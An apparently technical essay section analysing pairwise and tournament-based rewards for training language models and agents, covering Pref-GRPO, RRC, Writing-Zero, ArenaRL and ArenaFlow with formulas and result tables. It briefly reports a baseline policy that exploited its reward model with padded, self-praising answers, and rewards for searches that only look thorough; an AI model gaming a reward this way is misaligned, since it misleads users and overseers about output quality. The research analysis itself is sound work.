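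Judges can process many pairs in parallel, so the time needed does not rise in proportion to the number of comparisons. In a timing test by Wang, Li and colleagues, comparing all pairs in groups of eight took 7 seconds per training step, against 3 seconds for scoring each output separately. With groups of 16, the times were 22 and 5 seconds. Elimination tournaments need fewer comparisons, and a judge can also order the whole group in one call. In *GRRM*'s experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 70.1% of translation pairs correctly when it saw all the candidates together, compared with 56.2% when it scored each alone. Those groups had at most four short candidates, whereas eight complete agent rollouts would make a much longer prompt.

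### What the win rate optimises

Let $P(y\succ z)$ be the probability that the judge prefers output $y$ to output $z$. The other members of the group are random samples from the current policy $\pi$, so the expected win rate of $y$ is

$$W_\pi(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

$W_\pi(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a random output of the current policy. Because every comparison has one winner and one loser, the average of $W_\pi(y)$ over the policy's own outputs is always ½, however good the policy is. Developers therefore can't use the reward curve to see whether training is working. They have to compare the policy with something outside the group.

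The standard also rises as the policy improves. An itinerary that beat 80% of the group early in training may later beat only 30%, even though the itinerary is the same. Wang, Zhu and colleagues call this a moving target and add a term to the gradient to represent it. Including that term in training would exactly cancel the useful part of the gradient, because the average reward is ½ for every policy. GRPO never computes the term because it treats the rewards in a group as constants. Each update is therefore a step towards beating the current policy, and the standard shifts between updates.

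As a simplified example of where such steps lead, suppose a policy has three strategies for the day trip: a museum, a park and a boat trip. Each step multiplies a strategy's share of the outputs by its win rate and divides the result by the average win rate of ½. When two plans use the same strategy, each wins half the time. The example has no KL penalty or sampling noise.

With consistent preferences, the museum always beats the park and the boat, and the park always beats the boat. With cyclic preferences, the museum beats the park, the park beats the boat, and the boat beats the museum. Both columns give the shares of museum, park and boat as rounded percentages.

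| Step | Consistent preferences | Cyclic preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 / 30 / 50 | 20 / 30 / 50 |
| 2 | 59 / 35 / 6 | 15 / 50 / 35 |
| 4 | 97 / 3 / 0 | 24 / 63 / 13 |
| 6 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 40 / 6 |
| 8 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 82 / 8 / 11 |
| 10 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 66 / 1 / 33 |
| 12 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 21 / 1 / 78 |

Consistent preferences lead the policy to choose the museum. This would also happen, though more slowly, if the judge chose the museum only 60% of the time. The park becomes more common at first because it beats the boat trips, which make up half of the early groups, then becomes less common once it is compared mostly with the museum.

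Cyclic preferences make the policy rotate among the three strategies. The park becomes more common by beating the boat, the museum then becomes more common by beating the park, and the boat returns once museums are common. With very small steps, the policy would circle at a constant distance from an even mix, but with steps this large it moves further from that mix each cycle. In a real run, a strategy that makes up 1% of outputs is missing from about 92% of groups of eight, so one strategy may eventually disappear, which would end the rotation.

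In Song and colleagues' terms, the rotation produces historical exploration but little batch exploration. The policy keeps returning to different strategies over training, but a customer who asks for five options at step 8 would get about four museums on average.

A KL penalty limits both effects. If two strategies are equally common in the reference model and the judge prefers one with probability $p$, their win rates differ by $p-\tfrac12$, whatever their current shares. When the reward and penalty balance, the preferred strategy is $\exp((p-\tfrac12)/\beta)$ times as common as the other. With $\beta=0.04$, this factor is about 12 for a strategy that wins 60% of the time and about 270,000 for one that always wins. In practice, GRPO weakens the penalty by standardising the win rates. The win rates of eight strictly ordered rollouts have a standard deviation of 0.33, so standardising them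 triples every difference, which has roughly the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by three.

### Cycles in judges' preferences

Language model judges do produce cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare the answers that sets of three language models gave to the same instructions, and counted how often the choices contradicted each other. They ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results to reduce the effect of answer order.

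GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed widely in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%, regardless of how much the models differed. Tossing a fair coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely better than chance on this measure.

Both judges are several generations old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But rollouts from a single policy tend to be close in quality, and GPT-4-Turbo did worst when outputs were close. A group of eight contains 56 sets of three, so a rate of 8.5% would mean between four and five cycles per group on average.

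Part of the problem is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the higher score to the first text about 60% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that, for stronger judges, comparing each pair in both orders reduced the effect of this bias more than assigning the order at random, as RRC does. Better prompts seem to help little. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that earlier work tried six prompt templates with limited success, and proposes cleaning the judge's training data instead.

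A cycle can also reflect a real conflict between criteria. The museum may offer more shelter than the park, the park may be less expensive than the boat, and the grandparent may enjoy the boat more than the museum. If the judge gives most weight to whichever difference stands out in each pair, its choices will form a cycle even without random error.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues repair cycles with Kemeny aggregation, which looks for the order that contradicts the fewest votes. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of votes for $o_i$ over $o_j$, the best order minimises

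$$\sum_{i\text{ above }j} w_{ji}$$

Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair of itineraries. The museum beats the park 7–1, the park beats the boat 6–2 and the boat beats the museum 5–3. Each itinerary has one win, so plain win counts would give all three the same reward and the cycle would contribute nothing to learning. The order museum, park, boat contradicts 8 of the 24 votes, and the next best order contradicts 10. After the repair, the museum gets a reward of 0.2, the park 0.1 and the boat 0.

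A group of eight has 40,320 possible orders, so RRC uses a quicker approximation instead of checking them all. It accepts the most lopsided result first, then the next most lopsided, and discards any result that would complete a cycle. In the example, it accepts the museum over the park and the park over the boat, then discards the boat's narrow win over the museum. This method finds the best order here, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in general.

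The repair depends on having several votes per pair. With only one, the three orders that follow the cycle each contradict exactly one vote, so the choice between them is arbitrary. If the cycle comes from a real conflict between criteria, the repaired order assigns different rewards where a tie would be more accurate.

Repairing each group separately also may not stop the rotation. After repair, groups with all three strategies would favour the museum. But as parks become rare, more groups contain only museums and boats, and in those groups the boat wins 5–3. Repair leaves that result unchanged because nothing in the group contradicts it.

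### Fixed anchors or a moving standard

When anchors come from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a rollout's expected reward is proportional to its probability of beating a random output of that policy, so the same rollout has the same expected reward throughout training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that this makes training more stable. It also makes the average reward informative again, since a better policy beats more anchors.

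Fixed anchors would also stop the rotation in the three-strategy example, but the winner would depend on how often the reference policy picks each strategy. If the anchors are split among the strategies in the same shares as at step 0, the park wins 65% of its comparisons, the boat 45% and the museum 40%, and these rates stay the same. The policy settles on the park because the reference policy often picks the boat, which loses to the park.

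Xu and colleagues similarly found that the ranking of language models changed with the baseline model they were compared against. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with human preferences in Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. RRC's eight anchors should be less arbitrary than one baseline model, although they all come from the same policy.

Jia and colleagues reject fixed references for a different reason. They considered using a strong answer from an earlier group as the reference, but that answer soon becomes too easy to beat as the policy improves. Anchors have the same weakness. If each rollout independently has a 99% chance of beating each anchor, all eight rollouts will beat all eight anchors in about 53% of groups. Every advantage in those groups will be zero, so they provide no training signal. Even then, comparing rollouts within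 the group still separates better ones from worse ones.

Comparing rollouts with anchors reveals somewhat more about how much they differ in quality than comparing them with each other. With a consistent judge, win counts within a group reflect only order, because neighbours in the ranking always differ by exactly one win. Wang, Zhu and colleagues say that these counts also reflect how much better one rollout is than another. With anchors, two rollouts get equal rewards if no anchor falls between them and very different rewards if many do. The gap in reward therefore measures how many of the reference policy's outputs lie between the two rollouts, not their difference in value to the user.

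### The writing and image experiments

In the Writing-Zero experiments, the policy trained with a less accurate judge scored higher. The pairwise judge agreed with human preferences on 57.5% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for a conventional reward model trained on more data. But when a separately trained reward model scored both policies on a set of user requests, the policy trained with the pairwise judge received 3.84 and the one trained with the conventional model received 2.83.

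The conventionally trained policy had learned to exploit its reward model. Its answers were on average 45% longer and included long passages explaining how well they met the request. Some became unreadable. This policy still scored higher on a public writing benchmark, 8.87 to 8.29, which Jia and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's bias toward such answers.

When training started from a model that had already learned to write from examples, human evaluators saw a much smaller difference. They preferred the pairwise-trained policy on 28 of 166 requests, the conventionally trained one on 18, and had no preference on the other 120. Because the judge and the algorithm changed together, the experiments can't show how much the random reference contributed.

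The Pref-GRPO experiments do separate the two. The table shows scores on UniGenBench, which tests whether images match detailed prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the evaluator.

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 61.30 |
| Separate scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates calculated from the same scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from a judge that compares pairs | 69.46 |

Converting scores to win rates accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84 points that Pref-GRPO gains over separate scores. The rest comes with the new judge, which also reasons before it chooses. Wang, Li and colleagues still consider the conversion the main stabilising factor, because it greatly reduced a drift towards unnaturally dark images. They show this with sample images but don't measure the drift directly.

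Pref-GRPO's explanation is that standardisation magnifies trivial differences between bunched scores, whereas win rates spread out between 0 and 1. But GRPO standardises win rates too. If eight images were equally good and the judge chose at random, the win rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, and GRPO would scale this noise up to the same size as the differences in a real ranking. Pairwise judging helps only if the judge's choices between similar images are more accurate than comparisons of their separate scores.

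Reversing 10% of the judge's choices at random lowered Pref-GRPO's score only from 69.46 to 67.92. On average, such errors compress the win rates towards ½, so the best image's rate falls from 1 to 0.9 and the worst image's rises from 0 to 0.1. Standardisation undoes this compression. The test doesn't cover consistent biases, such as a preference for dark images, which would change the order of the images.

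### The RRC experiments

Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that reward models which write out a judgment were clearly better than conventional ones at ranking answers, but hardly better as a source of rewards. Developers usually take the probability of the word that announces the model's choice as the reward. If the model reasons first, the reasoning has generally determined the choice before that word. In a check on a judge that rated single answers, 88% of these probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, so they barely distinguished between good answers.

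The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with groups of eight outputs. The judge was the same size and was trained on 40,500 human comparisons. AlpacaEval2 and Arena-Hard v2 measure how often an evaluator prefers the policy's answers to GPT-4-Turbo's. MMLU-Redux tests knowledge, and MATH-500 tests mathematics. The table covers policies that reason before answering.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
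|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Conventional reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Judge's probability, judge doesn't reason | 35.1 | 8.0 | 52.9 | 43.6 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| The same with eight votes and repair | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
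| The same with eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

The paper's headline gains are from 35.8 to 41.3 on AlpacaEval2, 8.0 to 11.2 on Arena-Hard v2 and 52.9 to 57.3 on MMLU-Redux. Each compares the best baseline on that test with the best version of RRC on that test. The improvement does not depend on this selection, because the version that uses anchors with eight votes beats both probability baselines on all three tests. On MMLU-Redux, which tests knowledge, the model scored 55.4 before reinforcement learning and training on probabilities lowered its score, so most of RRC's advantage there comes from avoiding that loss.

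RRC's advantage over the probability method doesn't come from extra judge calls. In a test with a smaller judge, Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of calls. The probability method with majority voting scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval2, compared with 36.4 for counting wins within the group and 35.8 for counting wins against anchors. The overall pattern also held for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

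The evidence for repairing cycles is weaker. Removing the repair lowered AlpacaEval2 scores by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger one, and MMLU-Redux scores by 1.3 and 1.5. AlpacaEval2 has 805 prompts, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. All four scores fell, but the AlpacaEval2 drops could be due to chance.

More votes and more anchors both improved results, with diminishing returns. At 256 anchors, performance levelled off or fell slightly, possibly because many of the anchors were near-duplicates. Comparing outputs with anchors worked better than comparing them within the group in most tests, but it also used 64 comparisons per group instead of 28, so the results don't establish that a fixed standard is better. It is puzzling that the run with anchors took less time despite the extra comparisons, at 10.6 hours versus 13.2.

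Performance also fell when $\alpha$ rose above 1, although GRPO should cancel any scaling factor. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that large values amplify noise. A simpler explanation applies to policies that reason first, which receive an extra reward of 1 for using the required answer format. The win count adds at most 0.7 when $\alpha=0.1$, less than the format reward, but up to 70 when $\alpha=10$, which makes the format reward almost negligible by comparison.

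### What win counting does to variety

The experiments with Writing-Zero, Pref-GRPO and RRC did not measure diversity or train agents that use tools. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses Writing-Zero and Pref-GRPO as baselines for travel and research agents, but compares them on quality. Any effect on exploration must therefore be inferred from the formulas.

Direct comparison should preserve more variety than GOPO in one respect. If a reward model always scores boat trips 0.01 higher than equally good museum visits, GOPO ranks the boat trips higher every time. A judge that compares two equally good plans directly may choose each about half the time. Their expected win rates are then equal, so the rewards don't push the agent to drop either.

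Voting weakens this protection. A judge that prefers the boat with probability 0.6 on a single vote will prefer it about 71% of the time by majority over eight independent votes, if ties are split evenly. With $\beta=0.04$ and unstandardised win rates, the boat would become about 190 times as common as the museum, rather than 12 times. RRC's scores rose as it added votes, but adding votes also turns a slight preference into a near-certain choice, and a developer who tracks only win rates wouldn't notice the museums disappearing.

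## Elimination tournaments for tool-using agents: ArenaRL and ArenaFlow

Comparing every pair of agent rollouts takes a lot of computation, because for each comparison the judge must read two complete attempts, including all their reasoning and tool calls. ArenaRL (Zhang et al., January 2026) uses a knockout tournament to rank a group of 16 rollouts with 30 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. ArenaFlow (September 2026), with the same first author, keeps the tournament and also trains on the judge's explanations of why a rollout won.

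### Why pointwise scores bunch together

Zhang and colleagues turned to tournaments because pointwise scores became less informative as the agent improved. The agent's rollouts for a request grew more alike, and the judge gave them increasingly similar scores. When the judge repeatedly scored the same group of rollouts for one request, a single rollout's score varied between repetitions about as much as the scores of different rollouts varied within one repetition.

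ArenaRL treats each score as the sum of true quality and noise, $\hat R=R^*+\varepsilon$. Suppose the standard deviation of the noise is 80% of the standard deviation of the scores in one round. Noise then accounts for $0.8^2$, or 64%, of the variance in the scores. True quality accounts for the other 36%, so its correlation with the score is $\sqrt{0.36}$, or 0.6. This correlation falls as the rollouts become more alike, but GRPO's standardisation keeps the update the same size, so a growing share of the update is noise.

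### How the judge compares two rollouts

ArenaRL's judge is Qwen3-Max, one of Alibaba's largest language models. It reads the user's request and two rollouts, including their reasoning, tool calls and final answers, and scores each rollout from 0 to 10 on several criteria. For travel requests, three criteria cover the search process (breadth, relevance and detail) and four cover the itinerary (relevance, feasibility, detail and clarity). The judge averages the scores in each group, rounds both averages to whole numbers, and combines them with weights of 0.6 for the search process and 0.4 for the itinerary.

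These weights can make the worse itinerary win. A rollout that scores 9 for its searches and 6 for its itinerary gets a total of 7.8, while one that scores 7 and 8 gets only 7.4, although its itinerary would serve the family better. Rewarding thorough searches may still produce better itineraries as training goes on, but it also rewards searches that only look thorough. For research reports the two parts have equal weight, and for writing tasks the final text has a weight of 0.6.

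Because the judge still assigns marks, some scores can still bunch together. Search processes with average marks of 7.67 and 8.33 both round to 8, so two rollouts can tie even when the judge gave them different marks. In the published pseudocode, the second-listed rollout wins a tied match, and in the first round this is always the lower seed.

To correct for position bias, ArenaRL's judge scores each pair twice, in opposite orders, and the program adds up each rollout's two scores. Suppose two itineraries deserve 7.4 and 7.6, and the judge adds 0.5 to whichever comes first. With the weaker one first, a single call gives 7.9 against 7.6, so the weaker one wins. Two calls give totals of 15.3 and 15.7, because each itinerary gets the bonus once.

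Adding scores also uses more information than counting choices. If the judge picks the first-listed plan both times, its two choices amount to a tie, but the total scores still favour the plan that won by the larger margin.

The correction is exact only if both rollouts receive the same bonus for coming first. It can fail if the bonus is larger for long plans than for short ones, or if a plan's marks are already so close to 10 that there's no room for the bonus. It has no effect on a judge's preference for length or a particular style, since these are the same in both positions. It also doubles the number of judge calls, from 30 to 60 for a group of 16.

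### The seeded knockout

In a group of eight, the program generates one rollout by greedy decoding, choosing the most probable token at every step. It samples the other seven with more randomness. The judge compares each of these seven with the greedy rollout, and the resulting scores determine the seeding. The greedy rollout's score is its average over the seven comparisons.

The first round pairs the first seed with the eighth, the second with the seventh, and so on. Winners advance until one rollout remains. The champion gets rank 0 and the losing finalist rank 1. The two semi-final losers take ranks 2 and 3, and the four first-round losers take ranks 4 to 7. The program orders rollouts that lost in the same round by the scores they accumulated in all their comparisons, including those used for seeding. It then converts ranks to rewards:

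$$r_i=1-\frac{\mathrm{Rank}(\tau_i)}{N-1}$$

Here $\tau_i$ is a rollout and $N$ is the group size. With eight rollouts, the rewards fall in equal steps from 1 to 0. After standardisation, the advantages run from 1.53 to −1.53, the same values that Pref-GRPO gives with a consistent judge. The tournament finds the order with fewer comparisons but doesn't change the reward for each place.

Without seeding, the two best of eight rollouts would meet in the first round one time in seven. Even if the judge made no mistakes, the second-best rollout would then finish fifth at best, with an advantage of −0.22 or lower, so training would make it less probable. Seeding also makes most first-round pairs unequal, and these are the easiest for a judge to get right. This matters because a loss in the first round lowers a rollout's rank the most.

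A knockout provides little direct information about the lower half of the group. The four first-round losers never play one another, so their order depends on scores from different matches. Comparing those scores is unreliable because they are bunched together.

The bracket also has a weakness for groups of 16, the size Zhang and colleagues used in their main travel and writing experiments. If every higher seed wins in the first round, the published pseudocode matches seed 1 with seed 3 and seed 2 with seed 4 in the second. Two of the top four seeds then go out before the semi-finals, while seeds 5 and 6 get through. Seeding should prevent these early matches, though their effect on the rewards is modest.

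### Five tournament formats

Zhang and colleagues compared the seeded knockout with four alternatives. Anchor-based ranking stops after the seeding stage, so it never compares two sampled rollouts directly. A Swiss-system tournament pairs rollouts with equal records for a fixed number of rounds and breaks ties by how many matches their opponents won. Double elimination starts with random pairings and removes a rollout after its second defeat. A round-robin compares every pair.

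ArenaRL trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each tournament format, using groups of eight attempts, then tested it on Open-Travel, the paper's benchmark of 250 travel requests. The win rate is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which judges preferred the agent's attempt to a fixed one by a strong proprietary model. The last column excludes searches for places near a given location, one of the five kinds of request.

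| Format | Comparisons, 8 rollouts | Comparisons, 16 rollouts | Mean win rate (%) | Without nearby searches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | – | 16.4 | 13.1 |
| Anchor only | 7 | 15 | 27.8 | 24.4 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 32 | 28.3 | 24.6 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30 | 30.2 | 24.6 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 30 | 32.5 | 23.2 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 120 | 32.9 | 24.5 |

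Zhang and colleagues chose the seeded knockout because it scores within half a point of the round-robin with half as many comparisons. But its lead over the other formats that use fewer comparisons than the round-robin comes entirely from nearby searches, where its win rate was 69.9%. On the other four kinds of request, it had the lowest average win rate of the five formats.

All five formats improved the agent substantially, and anchor-based ranking achieved about 69% of the round-robin's gain with a quarter of the comparisons. The experiment doesn't establish which format is best. With 250 test requests, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two training runs is even less certain.

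### Results against pointwise rewards

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained agents with GRPO, GSPO (a variant that clips the probability of a whole output instead of each token) and ArenaRL. All three runs started from the same model, already trained to imitate about 2,600 successful attempts by stronger models. The table also includes Writing-Zero and Pref-GRPO, which Zhang and colleagues later tested as baselines in *ArenaFlow*. Open-DeepResearch contains 100 requests that require web searches and a written report. Some attempts at these requests ran out of context (the amount of text the model can process at once) before producing an answer.

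| Training | Travel win rate (%) | Research win rate, valid answers only (%) | Valid research answers (%) | Research win rate, missing answers as losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32 | 5 |
| GRPO | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17 | 4 |
| GSPO | 17.2 | 25.2 | 21 | 5 |
| Writing-Zero | 25.8 | 40.1 | 88 | 35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 32.2 | 47.3 | 96 | 45 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99 | 64 |

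The last column is calculated from the two before it and counts a missing answer as a loss. By that measure, GRPO made the research agent slightly worse. GRPO's 25.2% comes from only 17 answers, while ArenaRL's agent finished nearly every task.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures under GRPO and GSPO to a bias towards long outputs and to the use of a single score, which cannot capture small improvements. This explanation is only partial. A judge can easily detect a missing answer, so if the pointwise reward had given missing answers zero, GRPO should have learned to avoid running out of context. Part of the gap may come from how the baselines handled missing answers.

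A larger difficulty is that the pointwise judge was given only final answers, while ArenaRL's judge also assessed the search process. The test scores both, so ArenaRL trained the agent on criteria that GRPO's reward left out. In the research scores, ArenaRL averaged 72.9% on the three criteria for the search process, and GRPO averaged 30.4%. On the four criteria for the answer, they averaged 57.9% and 21.3%. ArenaRL still has a large lead on the answer, which both judges assessed, but a better search also tends to improve the answer.

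Pref-GRPO is a cleaner comparison because its judge, like GRPO's, saw only final answers. On travel requests, switching from separate scores to paired comparisons accounts for 15.8 points of the 25.4-point gap between GRPO and ArenaRL. The other 9.6 points probably come more from grading the search process than from the tournament, since a knockout only approximates the full set of comparisons that Pref-GRPO makes.

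Three public writing benchmarks designed by other groups use different criteria from those used in training. On these, ArenaRL raised the average score from 72.2 to 80.3, and GRPO raised it to 73.6. Both methods started from the same model, but ArenaRL's judge again received the reasoning as well as the text.

### How far the judges can be trusted

Two language models judged the Open-Travel and Open-DeepResearch tests, and one of them, Qwen3-Max, had also been the judge during training. To check for overfitting to its preferences, Zhang and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of human evaluators and found 73.9% agreement. They conclude that ArenaRL's gains broadly match human assessments. An overall agreement rate can't establish this, because the models might have favoured the agent trained with Qwen3-Max in most of the cases where they disagreed with the humans. Separate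 human win rates for ArenaRL and GRPO would show whether human evaluators also found the gains.

The judge also has limited means of checking facts. Its instructions rule out using outside information, and Zhang and colleagues don't list the tools' replies among its inputs. A language model generates fictional timetables and fares for flights and trains, so a plan can win every match with a connection that doesn't exist.

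One of the paper's examples shows how a better plan can still fall short. A user asks for a two-day hiking trip from Chengdu for two people, with a budget of 600 yuan each. The agent trained by imitation sends them back to Chengdu on the first evening and out again the next morning. ArenaRL's agent looks up each sight, checks the route and finds accommodation near the trail. But its second day largely repeats the first day's walk, and its estimated cost of 460 to 610 yuan per person can exceed the budget. A rank reward shows that ArenaRL's plan is better, but not whether it stays within the budget.

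Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba laboratory that developed ArenaRL with the map service Amap, also reports that a "core business metric" for Amap's open-ended planning requests rose from 69% to 80%. The laboratory doesn't define this metric, so it is unclear how much users benefited.

### Do tournaments remove the noise?

Tongyi Lab says this is because relative rankings are inherently more robust to noise than scores. But the reward formula itself does not protect against noise. As with Pref-GRPO, it gives eight equally good itineraries the same spread of advantages as eight that differ widely in quality.

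Tournaments therefore help only if judges order rollouts more accurately when they see two together. The results for Pref-GRPO and the translation experiments in *GRRM* suggest that they often do. Zhang and colleagues measured the noise in pointwise scores but didn't report the same measurement for paired scores, which would have tested their explanation directly.

A judging error can also do more harm in a knockout than in a round-robin. If the judge picks the better of any two rollouts 70% of the time, the best of eight rollouts loses its first match 30% of the time, which puts it in the lower half and gives it a negative advantage. In a round-robin, it gets a negative advantage only if it wins three or fewer of its seven comparisons, which happens about 13% of the time. With a judge that is right 90% of the time, these figures fall to 10% and 0.3%. Seeding reduces the knockout's risk if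 the judge is more accurate on unequal pairs, but it helps least when all the rollouts are nearly alike.

The order swap could flag such cases. If most verdicts in a group reverse when the judge sees the rollouts in the opposite order, the ranking of those rollouts contains little information, and the program could skip the request or shrink its advantages. ArenaRL instead gives every group the full range of rewards.

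That fixed range is more useful early in training, when the agent fails at almost everything. If a pointwise judge gives every attempt zero, the agent learns nothing from GRPO, but a tournament still reinforces the least bad attempt. Zhang and colleagues started one run on nearby-search tasks from a general-purpose model, without an imitation stage. The model scored 0% at the start and peaked at 71% after 160 steps.

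ArenaRL's effect on variety is unclear because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure it. The travel win rate rose with group size, from 20.8% with two rollouts per group to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16. They attribute the gain to wider exploration, and a rare strategy is about twice as likely to appear in a group of 16 as in one of eight. But doubling the group size also doubles the data in each update, which could improve results without any new strategies.

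### Extra credit for decisive steps

In ArenaRL, every step of a winning rollout receives the same advantage, including a pointless map search. In *ArenaFlow*, Zhang and colleagues ask the judge to name the pivotal steps as well, meaning the actions that contributed most to the win. The program gives more weight to steps that the judge names in later rounds, where opponents are stronger. In a tournament with $D$ rounds, the weight for round $m$ is

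$$\omega_m=\frac{\exp(\eta m/D)}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\exp(\eta j/D)}$$

where $\eta$ controls how steeply the weights rise. Each step's score is the sum of the weights of the rounds in which it was pivotal. Dividing by the highest step score in the same rollout gives a value $g_i^k$ between 0 and 1 for step $k$, and the step's advantage becomes

$$A_i^k=A_i+\max(A_i,0)\,g_i^k$$

With 16 rollouts, the champion's ordinary advantage is 1.63. Setting $\eta=1$ gives the four rounds weights of 0.17, 0.21, 0.27 and 0.35. If the judge credits the first three wins to a search for step-free museums and the final to a check of the last train, the museum search gets an advantage of 3.25 and the train check gets 2.50. The other steps keep 1.63, so the pointless map search is still reinforced, though less than the two credited steps. Good steps in losing rollouts get no extra credit, and training discourages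 them along with the rest.

Dividing by the highest score limits the effect of the round weights. If a rollout wins only one match, its pivotal steps get $g=1$ whatever that round's weight. The weights therefore affect step credit only for the quarter of the group that wins at least two matches.

To check the judge's choices, Zhang and colleagues had three annotators label pivotal steps in a sample of 200 comparisons. Most annotators agreed with the judge on about 82% of the steps it named, and the judge found 77% of the steps the annotators named. This shows that the choices are plausible to people, but not that the steps caused the wins. Rerunning a rollout from just before a pivotal step, with a different action, would test that.

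### A memory of winning skills

ArenaFlow's second addition is a memory of written advice, called skills. After each match, the judge describes a reusable strategy based on what the winner did well and the loser did badly. A language model merges the descriptions from the champion's matches into one skill, then adds it to the memory or uses it to update a similar entry.

One such skill, for scenic trips by car, requires the agent to look up each sight by its official name, check whether the cable car costs extra, and find a hotel within a kilometre. The answer must include an itemised budget and a statement that the plan stays within it, and the agent must never claim this when the total is too high. Skills like this can convey a hard limit that a rank reward leaves out. They can also turn the judge's presentation preferences into instructions for later trips.

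When a new request arrives, the program retrieves three skills and inserts them into the prompt for every rollout in the group. It selects them by adding a skill's similarity to the request and 0.2 times its utility, a running average of how helpful the skill has been. The judge states which skills the winners used in their pivotal steps, and each skill $s$ collects credit $C_s$, weighted by round. The program then compares it with the other retrieved skills:

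$$z_s=\frac{C_s-\mu_C}{\max_{s'}|C_{s'}-\mu_C|}$$

Here $\mu_C$ is the average credit of the retrieved skills, and $z_s$ is included in the running average. A skill is removed from the retrieval pool if its utility is negative after at least five evaluations.

Like a rank reward, this formula ignores how large the differences between groups are. Credits of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 give values of 1, 0 and −1, and so do credits of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. A helpful skill can therefore drop out of use because the program keeps retrieving it alongside slightly better ones. Without this pruning, the memory grew to 800 skills in 100 training steps, compared with about 248 with pruning.

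### ArenaFlow's results and costs

ArenaFlow reached 55.4% on Open-Travel and 69.1% on Open-DeepResearch. In the same experiments, ArenaRL reached 35.9% and 54.7%, compared with 41.8% and 64.3% in the original ArenaRL paper. A likely reason is that these ArenaRL runs, like ArenaFlow's, skipped the imitation stage.

Without the imitation stage, ArenaRL had a lower average and scored lower on four of the five types of request, but it scored higher on multi-day trips, at 38.4% compared with 21.0%. The imitation data included no multi-day trips, so imitation may have limited the agent to the kinds of plan it had seen. The original runs also started from a different version of Qwen3-8B, which could explain some of the difference.

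Removing parts of ArenaFlow had the following effects on its travel results.

| Version | Mean win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full ArenaFlow | 55.4 |
| Equal weights for all rounds | 51.1 |
| No utility estimates for skills | 50.7 |
| No extra credit for pivotal steps | 48.6 |
| No skill memory | 41.2 |
| ArenaRL | 35.9 |

The memory contributes most, adding 12.7 points to ArenaRL on its own. Step credit alone adds 5.3, so their separate effects account for most of the combined gain of 19.5 points. The agent's prompt on Open-Travel includes a slot for retrieved skills, so the agent probably had access to the memory during testing as well as training. Testing it with an empty memory would show how much the policy had learned and how much depends on the advice in the prompt.

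The gains don't seem to depend on training and testing with the same judge. ArenaFlow scored 56.8% when trained with GPT-5 as the judge, although neither test judge is an OpenAI model. On DeepResearch Bench, an outside benchmark judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, ArenaFlow scored 43.2, ArenaRL 37.6, Pref-GRPO 34.1 and GRPO 28.6.

ArenaFlow costs little more than ArenaRL. The next table gives the cost of training with eight groups of 16 rollouts.

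| Method | Judge and other model calls | Tokens (millions) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 128 | 0.29 | 57 min |
| ArenaRL | 240 | 1.52 | 1 h 16 min |
| ArenaFlow | 248 | 1.97 | 1 h 22 min |
| Pref-GRPO | 960 | 3.87 | 2 h 2 min |

Eight seeded knockout tournaments with 16 entrants each contain exactly 240 comparisons, so these runs either dropped the order swap or counted both orders of a comparison as one call. ArenaFlow's eight extra calls match one skill merger per group.

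### Does the memory explore or exploit?

Zhang and colleagues describe the skills as guidance for exploration, but reusing them is closer to exploitation because the memory stores what has already won. Only a champion's matches produce new skills, so a promising strategy that loses in the semi-final gets no entry of its own. All 16 rollouts in a group also receive the same three skills, which probably makes their plans more alike and reduces batch exploration.

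The retrieval rule reinforces early success because skills with high utility are retrieved more often, and the program updates utility only for retrieved skills. A new skill can stay in the pool until it has had five evaluations, but it gets no bonus for being untried, unlike the rarely seen answers in Song and colleagues' experiments. If an established skill has a utility of 0.8 and a new one starts at zero, the new skill's similarity to the request must be at least 0.16 higher for it to rank ahead.

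The memory can still help historical exploration by preserving rare discoveries. If the night train wins a tournament once, the program can suggest it to all 16 rollouts for the next similar request. Reinforcement learning alone might need many wins to make the night train that common. The memory helps only with strategies that the agent has already found by other means.

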